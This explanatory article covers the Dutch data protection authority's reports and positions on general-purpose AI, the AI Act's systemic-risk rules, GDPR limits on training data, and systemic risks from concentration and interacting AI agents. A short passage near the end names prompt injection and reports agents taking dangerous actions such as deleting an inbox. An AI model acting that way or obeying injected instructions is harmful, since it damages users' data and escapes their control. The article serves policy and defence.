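# The Dutch data protection authority on general-purpose AI and systemic risk

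## The regulator, its reports and the law on general-purpose AI

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) is the data protection authority of the Netherlands. Its main task is to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Since January 2023 it has also been responsible for monitoring the risks of algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) across Dutch society and helping other regulators deal with them. In this second role it has often commented on general-purpose AI, meaning models such as those behind ChatGPT, which can write, translate, program and answer questions, and which other companies use to build products. The force of each comment depends on which of the AP's tasks it falls under and on how the EU's AI Act divides the supervision of these models.

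### A coordinator without new powers

The Dutch coalition parties promised a supervisor for algorithms in their agreement of December 2021. The best-known reason was the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly using a risk-selection algorithm that counted foreign nationality as a risk factor.

The interior ministry set out a modest design in its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022), a letter to parliament. A consultancy had told the government in 2019 that supervisors already had the legal powers they needed over algorithms in the public sector. Many of the experts the ministry consulted in 2022 thought that no single regulator could oversee all of AI, because judging a system takes knowledge of the sector that uses it. They also saw little use in a new complaints desk,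 since citizens already faced a "jungle" of them. The ministry settled on three goals: to detect and analyse risks that cut across sectors, to improve cooperation between supervisors, and to work towards shared explanations of the rules. The budget was €1 million in 2023, rising to €3.6 million a year from 2026.

The AP gave this work to a new Department for the Coordination of Algorithmic Oversight (Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes, DCA). The DCA can gather signals, publish analyses, bring regulators together and advise ministers, but it cannot forbid an algorithm or fine anyone. A year later, in a further *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), the ministry stressed that other supervisors keep their own powers. The consumer and market authority, for instance, can act when a company uses algorithms to mislead consumers. The AP can also issue warnings,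 halt data processing and impose fines, but does so under the GDPR, and only where an algorithm handles personal data.

Two cases from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) illustrate the difference. The tax authority uses more than a hundred algorithmic models, for purposes that include selecting tax returns for checking. The AP had already fined it several times and has kept it under intensified supervision since 2024. In 2025 the AP found that the tax authority had carried out a privacy assessment for only a small part of the models. It urgently requested a plan to bring all of them within the law, and will check progress for years. In the second case, before the 2025 parliamentary election, the AP asked four well-known chatbots for voting advice on behalf of invented voters whose profiles matched the various parties. The chatbots sent most left-wing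 profiles to one party and most right-wing profiles to another, and almost never recommended a centre party. The AP warned voters and called on the providers to take effective measures, but issued no orders.

### The periodic reports

The DCA's main product is a report on AI and algorithms in the Netherlands, known by its Dutch initials as the RAN, which the AP aims to publish twice a year. Six editions have appeared:

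- RAN 1, July 2023: a first survey of the field. In the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2023), the DCA called for a catch-up effort on "traditional" algorithms, some of which organisations had used for years without accounting for them. It thought the debate about a six-month pause in AI development worth having, but also a possible distraction from problems already present.
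- RAN 2, winter 2023/24: generative AI and the large models underneath it. The Dutch cover of Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2023) gives the season as autumn; publication followed in December.
- RAN 3, summer 2024: AI and democracy. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024) has chapters on the supply of information, on democratic control of AI, and on systems that profile and select people.
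- RAN 4, February 2025: chatbots that people use as friends or therapists. The interior ministry, replying to it in a *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), dates it to 12 February.
- RAN 5, July 2025: emotion recognition, which according to Security Management's *AP waarschuwt voor inzetten AI bij herkennen van emoties* the AP considers to rest on disputed assumptions about emotions and how far anyone can measure them.
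- RAN 6, February 2026: AI in recruitment, with a separate chapter on systemic risk.

Cover dates and publication dates can differ by some weeks. Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* dates the fifth edition to 15 July 2025 and the sixth, which has February on its cover, to 5 March 2026.

The first edition was a report on algorithmic risks, and the next three were reports on "AI and algorithm risks". The AP dropped "risks" from the title with RAN 5 in July 2025, and the series is now called "AI & Algorithms Netherlands". The AP's description of the series also changed, from trends in risks in the fourth edition, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025), to "opportunities and risks" in RAN 6. These changes are little evidence of a softer stance, since most of the sixth edition's key messages still concern risks or gaps in control.

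RAN 6 appears to be the latest edition as of early December 2026. On a half-yearly schedule, a seventh was due in the summer, but the AP's statements since then have dealt with single subjects. In August it urged certain organisations to prepare for a test they must carry out from December 2027 before using high-risk AI (Monterie, 2026, *AP waarschuwt*). At the end of October, after a sample check, it warned about the use of AI by debt collection agencies. Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026) does not connect that warning with a new RAN.

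### How the control overview works

The control overview (*beheersingsbeeld*), a table near the front of RAN 6, lists nine conditions for managing AI responsibly in the Netherlands. The AP rates each condition "on course", "needs attention", "needs heightened attention" or "insufficient progress", and includes the previous rating and a short explanation.

| Condition | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025/26 |
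|---|---|---|
| Grip on the development of the technology | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
| Understanding and control of new risks | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
| Growth of a national AI ecosystem | Attention | On course |
| Public trust, attention and knowledge | On course | On course |
| Frameworks and powers for supervision | Attention | Insufficient progress |
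| Usable, harmonised standards | Heightened attention | Insufficient progress |
| Registration and transparency | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Sight of incidents and learning from them | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Governance, risk control and auditing | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |

The ratings are judgements, and the table contains no scores or formula that an outsider could use to recalculate them. The AP assumes that AI demands a higher level of control every year, so a condition's rating can drop a step even if the condition has not changed.

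The rating for supervision fell the most. In RAN 4 the AP had rated the frameworks and powers for supervision "on course", and a year later they had the lowest rating. The AP's reasons were that the Netherlands had missed the deadlines for setting up supervision under the AI Act, the national implementing law was missing, and nobody had settled the AP's own funding for 2026. Of roughly ten technical standards that companies need to comply with the Act, only one was far enough along for consultation in the autumn of 2026. The AP has a stake in this rating, since it is grading the government on whether the AP receives powers and money, though the missed deadlines are easy to check. Soon after publication, the AP urged the new government to move faster (MLex, *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government*, 2026).

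None of the nine conditions is specifically about the most capable models. The first two come closest, but they cover all kinds of new technology. The rules for the most capable models are in European law.

### General-purpose models in the AI Act

In 2023 the AP, like most people in the debate, usually wrote of "foundation models". Researchers at Stanford University had introduced the term in 2021 for large models, trained on broad data, that serve as the base for many different applications. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, instead uses the legal term "general-purpose AI model", or GPAI model. Article 3 defines this as a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other systems. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release. In guidelines of July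 2025, the European Commission added a rule of thumb that a model counts as a GPAI model if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

Within this group, the Act singles out GPAI models with systemic risk. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that others build on it. A small program that brings down a payment system would not meet this definition, however great the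 damage. The AP, by contrast, uses "systemic risk" for threats to society or a vital system, whatever the size of the model.

Article 51 offers two ways into the class. A model belongs in it if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, or ten million billion billion. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model, despite its training compute, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. For that decision Annex XIII lists seven criteria:

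- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used in training, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy;
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, taking in the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can reach;
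- its impact on the EU market, which the law presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the Union;
- the number of registered end users.

So compute above the threshold creates a presumption and triggers notification, but the Commission may consider factors well beyond compute. It can also change the threshold by delegated act.

Article 53 requires providers of GPAI models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Providers outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it.

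For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four more obligations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises GPAI models; and secure the model and its infrastructure against intrusion. Providers can rely on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

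These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Who supervises a chatbot

If a Dutch employment agency uses an American company's model to build a chatbot that answers job seekers on its website, three kinds of supervisor have a role.

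The AI Office supervises the model. It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, restrict the model or take it off the market. No Dutch authority has these powers. A national authority that cannot complete an investigation of a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office for help, and the AI Office then has 30 days to provide the relevant information. Under the Commission's guidelines, an agency that adapts the model becomes a model provider only if, as a rule of thumb, the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

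National market surveillance authorities supervise the chatbot as a product. Since August 2026, job seekers must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine. If the agency lets the system select candidates, the use becomes high-risk and must meet much heavier requirements. National law determines which Dutch authority checks compliance. In November 2024, the AP and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure (RDI) proposed in RDI's *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024) that market surveillance authorities work closely with sector regulators and with bodies that protect fundamental rights. A draft implementing act followed on 20 April 2026, according to Agent Liability (2026), a website for operators of AI agents, and was still not law in June. When the same company makes both the model and the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office may also supervise the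 chatbot under the AI Act.

Data protection authorities supervise the use of personal data, whatever the AI Act provides. The AP can investigate what the agency does with applicants' details. It has less power over the American developer, because under the GDPR the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment takes the lead. For many American technology firms, that country is Ireland. The EDPB (2024), the board of European data protection authorities, has warned of coordination problems where AI supervision and data protection overlap closely.

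A Dutch court case against Meta shows how such a division works under a related law, the Digital Services Act. The AP supervises part of that act in the Netherlands, including the rules on the transparency of recommendation algorithms. In 2025 the campaign group Bits of Freedom objected that Facebook and Instagram hid the option of a feed without profiling. RAN 6 explains that the AP had no authority to act because Meta has its European seat in Ireland and runs very large platforms, which fall under the Irish regulator and the Commission. Bits of Freedom went to court itself and won. Under the GDPR, the AP can act directly against an American company that has no European establishment, as it did in 2024 when it fined the face-recognition firm Clearview AI €30.5 million.

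Most of what the AP has published about frontier models, the most capable models of the day, is therefore advice. The AP asks for different rules on foundation models and criticises the compute threshold to persuade legislators, the Commission and the companies, but none of them has to follow its advice.

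## What the AP wants from the rules for foundation models

The AP set out its position on foundation models in RAN 2, published in December 2023, shortly after EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act. It wanted developers to investigate and reduce the harms they could reasonably foresee from their models, and further guidance for organisations that use them. In 2025 it added a data protection argument, which has larger consequences because the AP estimates that most existing models do not comply with the GDPR.

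### Risks of use and systemic risks

The English edition of RAN 2, the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands*, explains that a foundation model is only the starting point for a product. A developer trains the model on large amounts of text, images or sound, adapts it to a task, often by having people compare its answers, and adds filters. The same language model can become a polite customer service chatbot or a tool that writes weather forecasts. RAN 2 therefore separates the risks of using such a product from the systemic risks that arise when many products depend on a few models.

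The risks of using generative AI come mainly from errors, chance and bias. The AP disliked the word "hallucination" for errors because it makes a by-product of generating plausible text sound mystical and human. Some errors are hard to notice because they agree with the user's own mistake. If someone asks why West Germany lost the 1974 World Cup final to the Netherlands, a model may answer that the Dutch were strong and scored early, although West Germany won. The AP advised against using generative AI as a search engine, fact database or calculator unless it has suitable plug-ins and the user can check its steps.

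Careful users can do little about systemic risks. Only large technology companies seem able to afford to train foundation models, and a fault or security hole in one popular model can affect every service built on it. If recruiters all use related models, the same applicants may lose out everywhere, and testing one system at a time won't reveal this. RAN 2 also warns that models may get worse as more of their training data comes from other models, just as a photo of a photo is less sharp than the original.

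For these reasons the AP welcomed the AI Office, which it expected to be agile enough to respond to new capabilities. The AP promised to contribute risk alerts and advice on further rules. According to press estimates at the time, only OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini might exceed the AI Act's compute threshold, so the strictest duties would have covered very few models. The AP also wanted an impact assessment designed for generative AI, suitable auditing standards, and a kind of manual from developers on the dangers of using a model for different purposes. It suggested borrowing the circuit breaker from financial markets, which halts trading automatically when risks pass a set limit. Until such measures were ready, it advised caution in developing and using the technology.

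Two months earlier, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had commented on the interior ministry's draft position on generative AI in government, writing that "responsible" meant at least in line with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the principles of the GDPR. Government policy later became more welcoming of generative AI. The government-wide position of April 2025 puts the opportunities first, although it says civil servants should in principle not use generative AI on consumer terms. It also states a preference for open-source products and EU partners, according to *Kader verantwoord gebruik generatieve AI RKIs*, a framework for state research institutes.

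### Why most models fall short of the GDPR

The AP's legal argument appears in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Moving forward responsibly* (2025), a consultation paper of May 2025. The AP estimated that "the vast majority" of generative AI models fall short of lawfulness (the English version has "legitimacy"). The paper contains no audit of individual models. The AP reasoned from the way developers collect training data:

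1. Developers need so much material that they scrape, or automatically copy, almost everything publicly accessible on the internet. Personal data almost certainly comes with it, so the GDPR applies from the first step.
2. Any use of personal data needs a legal basis. Developers usually have no contact with the people whose data they scrape, which appears to leave only "legitimate interest". They must have such an interest, show that they need the data, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh their own. Collecting less, and anonymising data before training, makes this easier.
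3. The GDPR prohibits the processing of special categories of data, such as health, religion and political opinions, unless an exception applies. For scraped data, the only realistic exception is that people have clearly made the information public themselves. The internet also contains such information that others have posted about them.
4. It is therefore plausible that developers collected some special-category data unlawfully. The AP accepts that this is a small part of the whole, but does not think that this makes the collection lawful.

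The AP's view of legitimate interest has met resistance. In May 2024 it announced that scraping by private organisations would in many cases infringe the GDPR. Dutch lawmakers and the European Commission criticised this position, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *EU Regulator Adopts Restrictive GDPR Position on Data Scraping Impacting AI Technologies* (2024). The AP had also held that a commercial interest could not by itself be a legitimate interest. In its annual report on 2024, it acknowledged that the EU's Court of Justice had decided otherwise in a case about the Dutch tennis association. That ruling helps AI companies with the second step of the argument, but the ban on processing special categories of data remains.

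The AP concluded that AI developers must check, before they scrape, whether an exception to the ban on processing special-category data applies. The best counterargument may be the treatment of search engines, which also copy web pages without knowing in advance what is on them. The Court ruled in 2019 that a search engine operator has to assess special-category data only after someone has asked for its removal. In the consultation paper, the AP considered whether AI developers could claim the same treatment. Both collect as much as they can, and copying pages once for training may affect people less than indexing them continuously. But a search engine can delete a result, while nobody can yet guarantee the removal of a piece of information from a trained model. The public's right to information, which counted in favour of search engines, is also a weaker argument for models, because people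 use them for many other purposes. The AP did not rule out that the Court's approach might one day extend to trained models.

In its July 2026 guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB (2026) still asks those responsible to analyse, case by case, whether the reasoning in a Court ruling applies to their own processing.

### Conditions for lawful development and use

The AP nevertheless saw a way to develop and use generative AI lawfully. Its consultation paper sets five conditions:

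- Developers, and companies that adapt a model, obtain their training data lawfully.
- They clean the data before training and remove as much personal data as possible.
- Everyone in the chain has a way of handling requests to see, correct or delete personal data.
- They decide in advance what they will use personal data for, and tell the people concerned.
- Organisations that deploy an application make sure it produces as little false or unwanted personal data as possible, for example by having it consult sources before answering.

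Deletion is the hardest of these in practice. "Machine unlearning", a set of techniques for removing particular data from a finished model, cannot yet guarantee removal, so the AP considers retraining the only solution. It suggests that developers retire old models quickly and train new ones without the disputed data. A company that only uses a model cannot retrain it, so it would need a contract obliging the developer to supply a version without that data. Without such agreements, the AP writes, providing foundation models "cannot be considered lawful". A small Dutch company seems unlikely to get such a promise from one of the largest AI developers.

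By this time the AP was itself using the word "hallucination" to draw a legal distinction. People can ask for the deletion of a personal detail that a model reproduces from its training data, but a detail the model has invented was never in that data and so can't be deleted from it.

The AP relied on Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board for the legal position of companies that use someone else's model. The Irish regulator had asked the board when an AI model counts as anonymous, when developers can rely on legitimate interest, and how unlawful development affects later use (EDPB, 2025, Dutch version). The AP follows the board in holding that if the developer has verifiably anonymised the model, unlawful training does not affect the company using it, though the company still needs a legal basis for any personal data it processes itself. If the model is not anonymous, using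 it is not automatically unlawful, but the company must adequately assess how the developer obtained the data.

The AP then adds that a company cannot use a model if the assessment shows that its training data included special categories of data, because no exception will be available. The board's opinion contains no such rule, since it left special categories outside its analysis. If developers scraped nearly the whole public internet, as the AP believes, the rule would stop any company that investigates properly from using most models that are not anonymous. A company that investigates less thoroughly might find no obstacle. The AP's claim that use is "not inherently unlawful" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, and whether companies can use large models depends heavily on whether those models can pass a test of anonymity.

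### From the consultation to the final vision

The AP had consulted on a broader vision of generative AI at the same time. The final version, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verantwoord vooruit* (2026), appeared in February and does not repeat the estimate about the vast majority of models. It states that lawful development and use are possible under the GDPR, though with challenges, and that European regulators still have to work out further positions. The AP asks that third-party models have "an acceptable level of anonymity" as described by the EDPB, which is milder than the consultation paper's ban on using models with special-category data.

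The change of tone is weak evidence that the AP had abandoned its legal argument. The estimate came from the separate paper on GDPR conditions, and the AP had postponed the final version of that paper from 2025 to 2026. The vision is about the kind of society the AP hopes for, and it uses four scenarios for 2030, which combine the effectiveness of EU rules with the adoption of generative AI:

| | Low adoption | High adoption |
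|---|---|---|
| Ineffective EU rules | **Missed opportunities:** complex rules and box-ticking stop European projects, while foreign systems still cause serious incidents | **Wild West:** irresponsible products win, incidents are common and supervisors cannot keep up |
| Effective EU rules | **In the bunker:** people are well protected, but few products reach the market and Europe falls behind | **Values at work:** responsible products become the norm and developers learn from incidents |

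The AP prefers the scenario "Values at work". It attaches no probabilities to its scenarios and admits that many of the forces behind them are outside its control. The preferred scenario also has drawbacks, including people leaving medical advice to chatbots and a possible decline in reading and writing skills. It also assumes that developers can remove personal data from models by 2030, although the AP wrote in its legal paper that no technique could yet guarantee this.

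Organisations had meanwhile been asking for something more practical. ECP's *Break-out sessie* (2025) summarises a session in which two AP advisers led participants through three invented cases. In one, a company wanted to train AI on old customer service chats, which raised legal problems partly because it had not informed customers clearly enough.

The AP published its guidance in July 2026, according to MLex's *GDPR obligations for gen-AI developers highlighted by Dutch data watchdog* (2026). GRC Report's *Dutch Privacy Regulator Draws GDPR Guardrails for Generative AI* describes a guide for developers and those responsible for deployment, and a checklist for organisations that want to buy or use generative AI. The guide covers legal bases, cleaning data and collecting data from sources other than the people concerned. The checklist helps organisations work out whether they want to use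 generative AI, whether they can, and whether the law allows it. The AP advises organisations to find out first whether they can do without personal data altogether. It calls the guide an initial interpretation of the GDPR, so developers still have no settled answer on training data.

### The code of practice and the AI Office

The AP's main practical concern with the AI Act is whether developers of GPAI models give enough information to the companies that build on them. The final vision describes the voluntary code of practice of July 2025 as one of that year's "responsible initiatives" and notes that most large providers had promised to follow it. Dutch regulators, coordinated by the AP and the digital infrastructure inspectorate RDI, had commented with the ministries on several drafts of the code through the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The AI Office supervises the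 models, so the Board is one of the few ways a national regulator can influence the rules for them.

Under the code, developers describe the type of training data, its origin and, in general terms, how they cleaned it. If a company uses such a model to build a high-risk system, such as one for selecting job applicants, the AI Act requires checks on bias, data quality and whether the data represent the people concerned. The AP thinks a general description will probably be too little for these checks in many cases, but that experience will have to show whether it is. Developers may have good reasons to withhold more, such as trade secrets, but the company is still responsible for meeting the high-risk rules.

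In its vision, the AP also calls for a way to make corrections throughout the AI chain. If a model turns out to contain personal data or produce harmful results, every company using it should be able to correct the problem. For example, the AP suggests registering which version of a model each high-risk application uses.

### Open models

Such corrections are harder with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. A developer who publishes a corrected version cannot recall the copies others already have. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also warns that public access makes it fairly easy to produce misleading material without leaving direct evidence that AI made it.

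Yet open models help with another of the AP's aims, because an organisation can run one on its own hardware, which keeps sensitive data under its control and makes it less dependent on a supplier. They can also help European developers get started faster. The AP adds that running a model safely takes expertise that smaller organisations may lack. It also points out that the US government encourages open models partly because they may become the world standard, and wants them to reflect American views. A European organisation that downloads an American model may therefore depend less on the supplier's servers but still rely on the choices its developers made.

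The AP does not say which kind of model it prefers. It believes that society can still influence the risks by encouraging or discouraging the release of models, and it calls for a broad public debate on this. The Dutch government had already gone further by preferring open-source products in its own work.

### Delay and simplification

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law, including the GDPR and the AI Act. The Commission argued that simpler rules would reduce bureaucracy for small and medium-sized companies and make Europe more competitive. The AP's final vision describes the package without supporting or opposing it.

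Parts of the AP's own work support the case for simplification. Two of its four scenarios show promising European companies failing or leaving because of complex or strict rules. In an earlier position paper, the AP accepted that calls from European business underlined the importance of AI innovation, but it also noted that many of the AI systems and algorithms investigated have shortcomings, for instance in controlling the risk of discrimination. Clearer rules would address the problem facing companies, though weakening the rules could make these shortcomings worse.

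The package's most important proposal for foundation models, as drafted in November 2025, would let developers keep leftover special-category training data in a model, under safeguards, if removing it took disproportionate effort. The AP considers this practice unlawful and thinks most models fall short on this point. The proposal would make the practice lawful without changing anything for the people whose data developers collected.

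Another proposal would make the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying GPAI model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Dutch regulators would then not supervise a chatbot such as ChatGPT under the AI Act, but they would still supervise a Dutch company's product based on someone else's model. The AP would keep its GDPR powers in both cases.

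The package also proposed to delay the rules for high-risk systems. In June 2026, as Agent Liability noted, these rules were still legally due to start on 2 August 2026, and the postponement to 2 December 2027 had not yet been adopted. By August the AP was telling organisations to prepare for the later date. The delay does not affect the duties for developers of GPAI models, which began in August 2025. For 28 months, the developer of a new model has duties under the AI Act, while a company that uses it to select job applicants does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. It will also take longer to find out whether the code of practice gives such companies enough information.

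The Netherlands has added its own delay, which is one reason RAN 6 gave supervisory powers its lowest rating. According to *AI in your Dutch business*, a guide by the law firm Law & More, the Dutch implementing act was still a bill after mid-August 2026. The planned structure relies on existing sector regulators, with RDI coordinating and the AP covering areas without a regulator. Until the act is in force, action against AI-related violations relies largely on the GDPR, which the AP already has the power to enforce.

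The AP will have less money for that work. *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the national budget gives the AP €56.8 million for 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026. In the AP's "Wild West" scenario, the rules fail partly because supervisors lack the means to enforce them.

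## Systemic risk and dependence on a few providers

EU rules on AI deal mostly with one model or product at a time. In the second chapter of RAN 6, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens discusses harm that arises when many organisations use similar systems, rely on the same supplier or connect their systems to one another. It argues that the law only partly covers this risk, and that ministries, regulators and policymakers will have to manage it together.

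### How a manageable risk becomes systemic

The AP defines systemic risks as risks that threaten society as a whole, not just individual citizens. They can affect large groups of people or vital functions such as government, democracy, healthcare, the financial system and critical infrastructure. They can be hard to predict, and the damage may take a long time to repair. As with climate change, no single organisation can do enough about them. The AP gives no numerical threshold for the people affected or the damage done, so calling a risk systemic remains a judgement.

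An ordinary risk can become systemic through what the AP calls transmission and amplification channels. The main ones are:

- **Concentration:** most organisations depend on one provider.
- **Interdependence:** systems or sectors have so many links that a failure in one brings down others.
- **Monoculture:** organisations use algorithms that work in much the same way, so they make the same mistakes at the same time.
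- **Feedback loops:** the output of an AI system becomes its input, for example as training data, and small errors build up.

In recruitment, several of these channels can work together. Suppose an employer uses software that ranks applicants higher if they have worked for many years without a break, a criterion that the AP says can disadvantage people with children. A parent whom this employer rejects can apply elsewhere, and the employer can correct the software, so the risk is manageable. But if most employers buy the same product, or competing products that do the same, the parent faces the same obstacle at most of them.

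Bias can also accumulate within a single job application, because software may influence who sees a vacancy, whose CV gets through and who does well in an assessment. If parents are 10 per cent less likely than others to pass each of four stages, they are about 34 per cent less likely to pass all four. Employers then hire fewer parents, and if the supplier trains its next version on those hires, the bias against parents may grow. The AP warns that whole groups could enter a downward spiral of status and opportunity.

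The AP acknowledges that there is only a limited public overview of the recruitment systems on the Dutch market and the organisations that use them. This makes it hard to tell whether a few products dominate.

Recruitment is one of six examples in the chapter:

| Example | How the risk spreads | What the AP bases it on |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and sectors that depend too much on specific AI models | One provider fails or withdraws | Comparisons with cloud services and email |
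| Algorithmic trading in securities and cryptocurrencies | Similar algorithms react in the same way | Crashes in 2010 and 2025 |
| Big Tech's power over public opinion | A few platforms and chatbots select what people see | Romania's repeated election and the AP's own voting test |
| Discrimination on recruitment platforms | Monoculture and feedback loops | Known biases in recruitment tools |
| AI in cybersecurity | Shared software and links to physical systems | A general analysis of threats |
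| Agentic AI | Agents react to one another | A scenario about cloud infrastructure |

The evidence is strongest for trading and elections, where the disruption affected a whole market or country. In the other cases, the AP mostly combines known weaknesses with an argument about how they could spread.

### Dependence on one provider

In RAN 2, the AP raised the market power of AI developers, pointing to the cost of training large models and to faults that could spread from one model to many services. By 2026 it was also worried about foreign governments. Security Management's *AP zonder duidelijke waarden dreigt het wilde westen van generatieve AI* summarises the AP's concern that many applications come from American companies at a time when states increasingly use economic ties to put pressure on each other.

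RAN 6 compares the AI market with cloud computing, where a small number of suppliers serve most customers. This makes services efficient and easy to expand, but a failure at one supplier, or an attack on it, may affect a large part of society at once. The Dutch central bank and the financial markets authority have similarly warned that if financial firms all rely on the same IT suppliers, they have fewer alternatives when something goes wrong.

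The AP also draws a comparison with the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which it says could carry out only basic tasks because American sanctions affected its mail servers. The AP fears that a public institution could become just as vulnerable if it relied on a single AI provider, because the Dutch authorities cannot always intervene with a foreign company.

A ministry that fears a breakdown at its AI provider can sign a contract with a second supplier. If it fears American sanctions, a second American supplier is little help, and it needs a European one or an open model it can run itself. The AP warns, though, that open models also make it easier to use powerful AI for dangerous purposes.

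Neither comparison concerns an AI model. The AP is writing mainly about a future in which governments use AI for more of their work, and it does not estimate how dependent the Dutch government is now. Replacing a chatbot that summarises documents is probably easier than moving years of email to another supplier. Switching becomes harder once an organisation has connected a model to its files, software and payments, as agents require.

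### Agents without an emergency brake

In its short version of RAN 4, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) had already mentioned AI agents as a development that makes AI harder to control. An agent can look things up, operate a computer, sign a digital contract or make a payment without a person approving each step. RAN 6 cites a McKinsey survey of almost 2,000 organisations in which a majority were experimenting with agents, although practical use lagged behind expectations. The AP also doubts that everything companies advertise as an agent is one.

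An agent's mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's, because an agent may order the wrong product, delete data or send money to the wrong person. The systemic risk arises when agents interact. In the AP's example of a travel service, separate agents arrange transport, accommodation and payment. Each may have its own safeguards, but together they can still produce a result that nobody intended.

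In the AP's larger scenario, agents manage cloud infrastructure and all redistribute computing capacity at the same time when a disruption occurs. If one data centre slows down, for instance, the agents move their work to another, which becomes overloaded, so they move it again. Each move may be sensible on its own, but the moves reinforce one another until digital services fail in several sectors. No party can see the whole system or correct it in time, and there is no clear emergency brake.

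The AP proposes building in safeguards from the start: human approval for critical decisions, mechanisms that stop an agent when it behaves abnormally, and stress tests that simulate chain reactions. Organisations should limit what agents may do and access, and keep an up-to-date overview of each agent's tasks, permissions and contacts with other agents. They may also need to restrict agents' access to outside sources, because there is no robust solution to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For whole sectors, the AP suggests safety standards for interactions between agents and central monitoring of unusual patterns.

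Some of these measures fit the scenario better than others. A person who has to approve every transfer of capacity may be too slow to stop a cascade, and waiting for approval removes much of the benefit of using agents. A stop button on one company's agent does not stop other companies' agents. Central monitoring could help, but the AP does not say who would run it or who could order all the agents to stop.

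The AP says such scenarios are "not hypothetical", because the technology is developing quickly. Fast development makes them more plausible, but the AP gives no example of interacting agents causing such a failure.

The AP's most concrete warning about agents concerned OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as an open-source agent, available since November 2025, that runs on the user's own computer and acts on its own initiative. On 12 February 2026 the AP warned of major security risks and advised organisations not to use such experimental agents on systems with sensitive or confidential data. In April the government repeated this advice in its answers to parliamentary questions, published as Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026). The government added that a 2025 survey of generative AI in government had found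 no sign of frequent use of autonomous assistants.

OpenClaw still grew, claiming more than three million users by April, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). The article also reported that a security company had seen such agents take about a dozen potentially dangerous actions, including deleting an email inbox.

TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* describes a leak at Moltbook, a separate platform for OpenClaw agents. Four days after Moltbook launched, a badly configured database exposed more than 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million API keys, which programs use like passwords. The leak supports the AP's point about concentration, since one mistake on a shared platform affected many agents. However, it was an ordinary data leak and did not involve a chain reaction among agents.

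The AP can fine a Dutch organisation that lets an AI agent leak personal data, but it has no comparable power to make cloud companies agree on an emergency brake.

### The argument against Article 51

In the AP's account, systemic risk depends on where and how people use a system, so even a simple algorithm can cause it. The AP therefore criticizes Article 51 of the AI Act, which, as the AP describes it, classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk once its training has used a certain amount of computation. The AP accepts that computation and complexity can matter, but concludes that this approach leaves out other risk factors and most of the channels it identifies.

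The AP finds the Digital Services Act closer to its own approach, because the act requires very large online platforms to assess the risks of their services in context. But it covers only those platforms, so a simple algorithm that many firms use in a closely connected sector could fall outside both laws.

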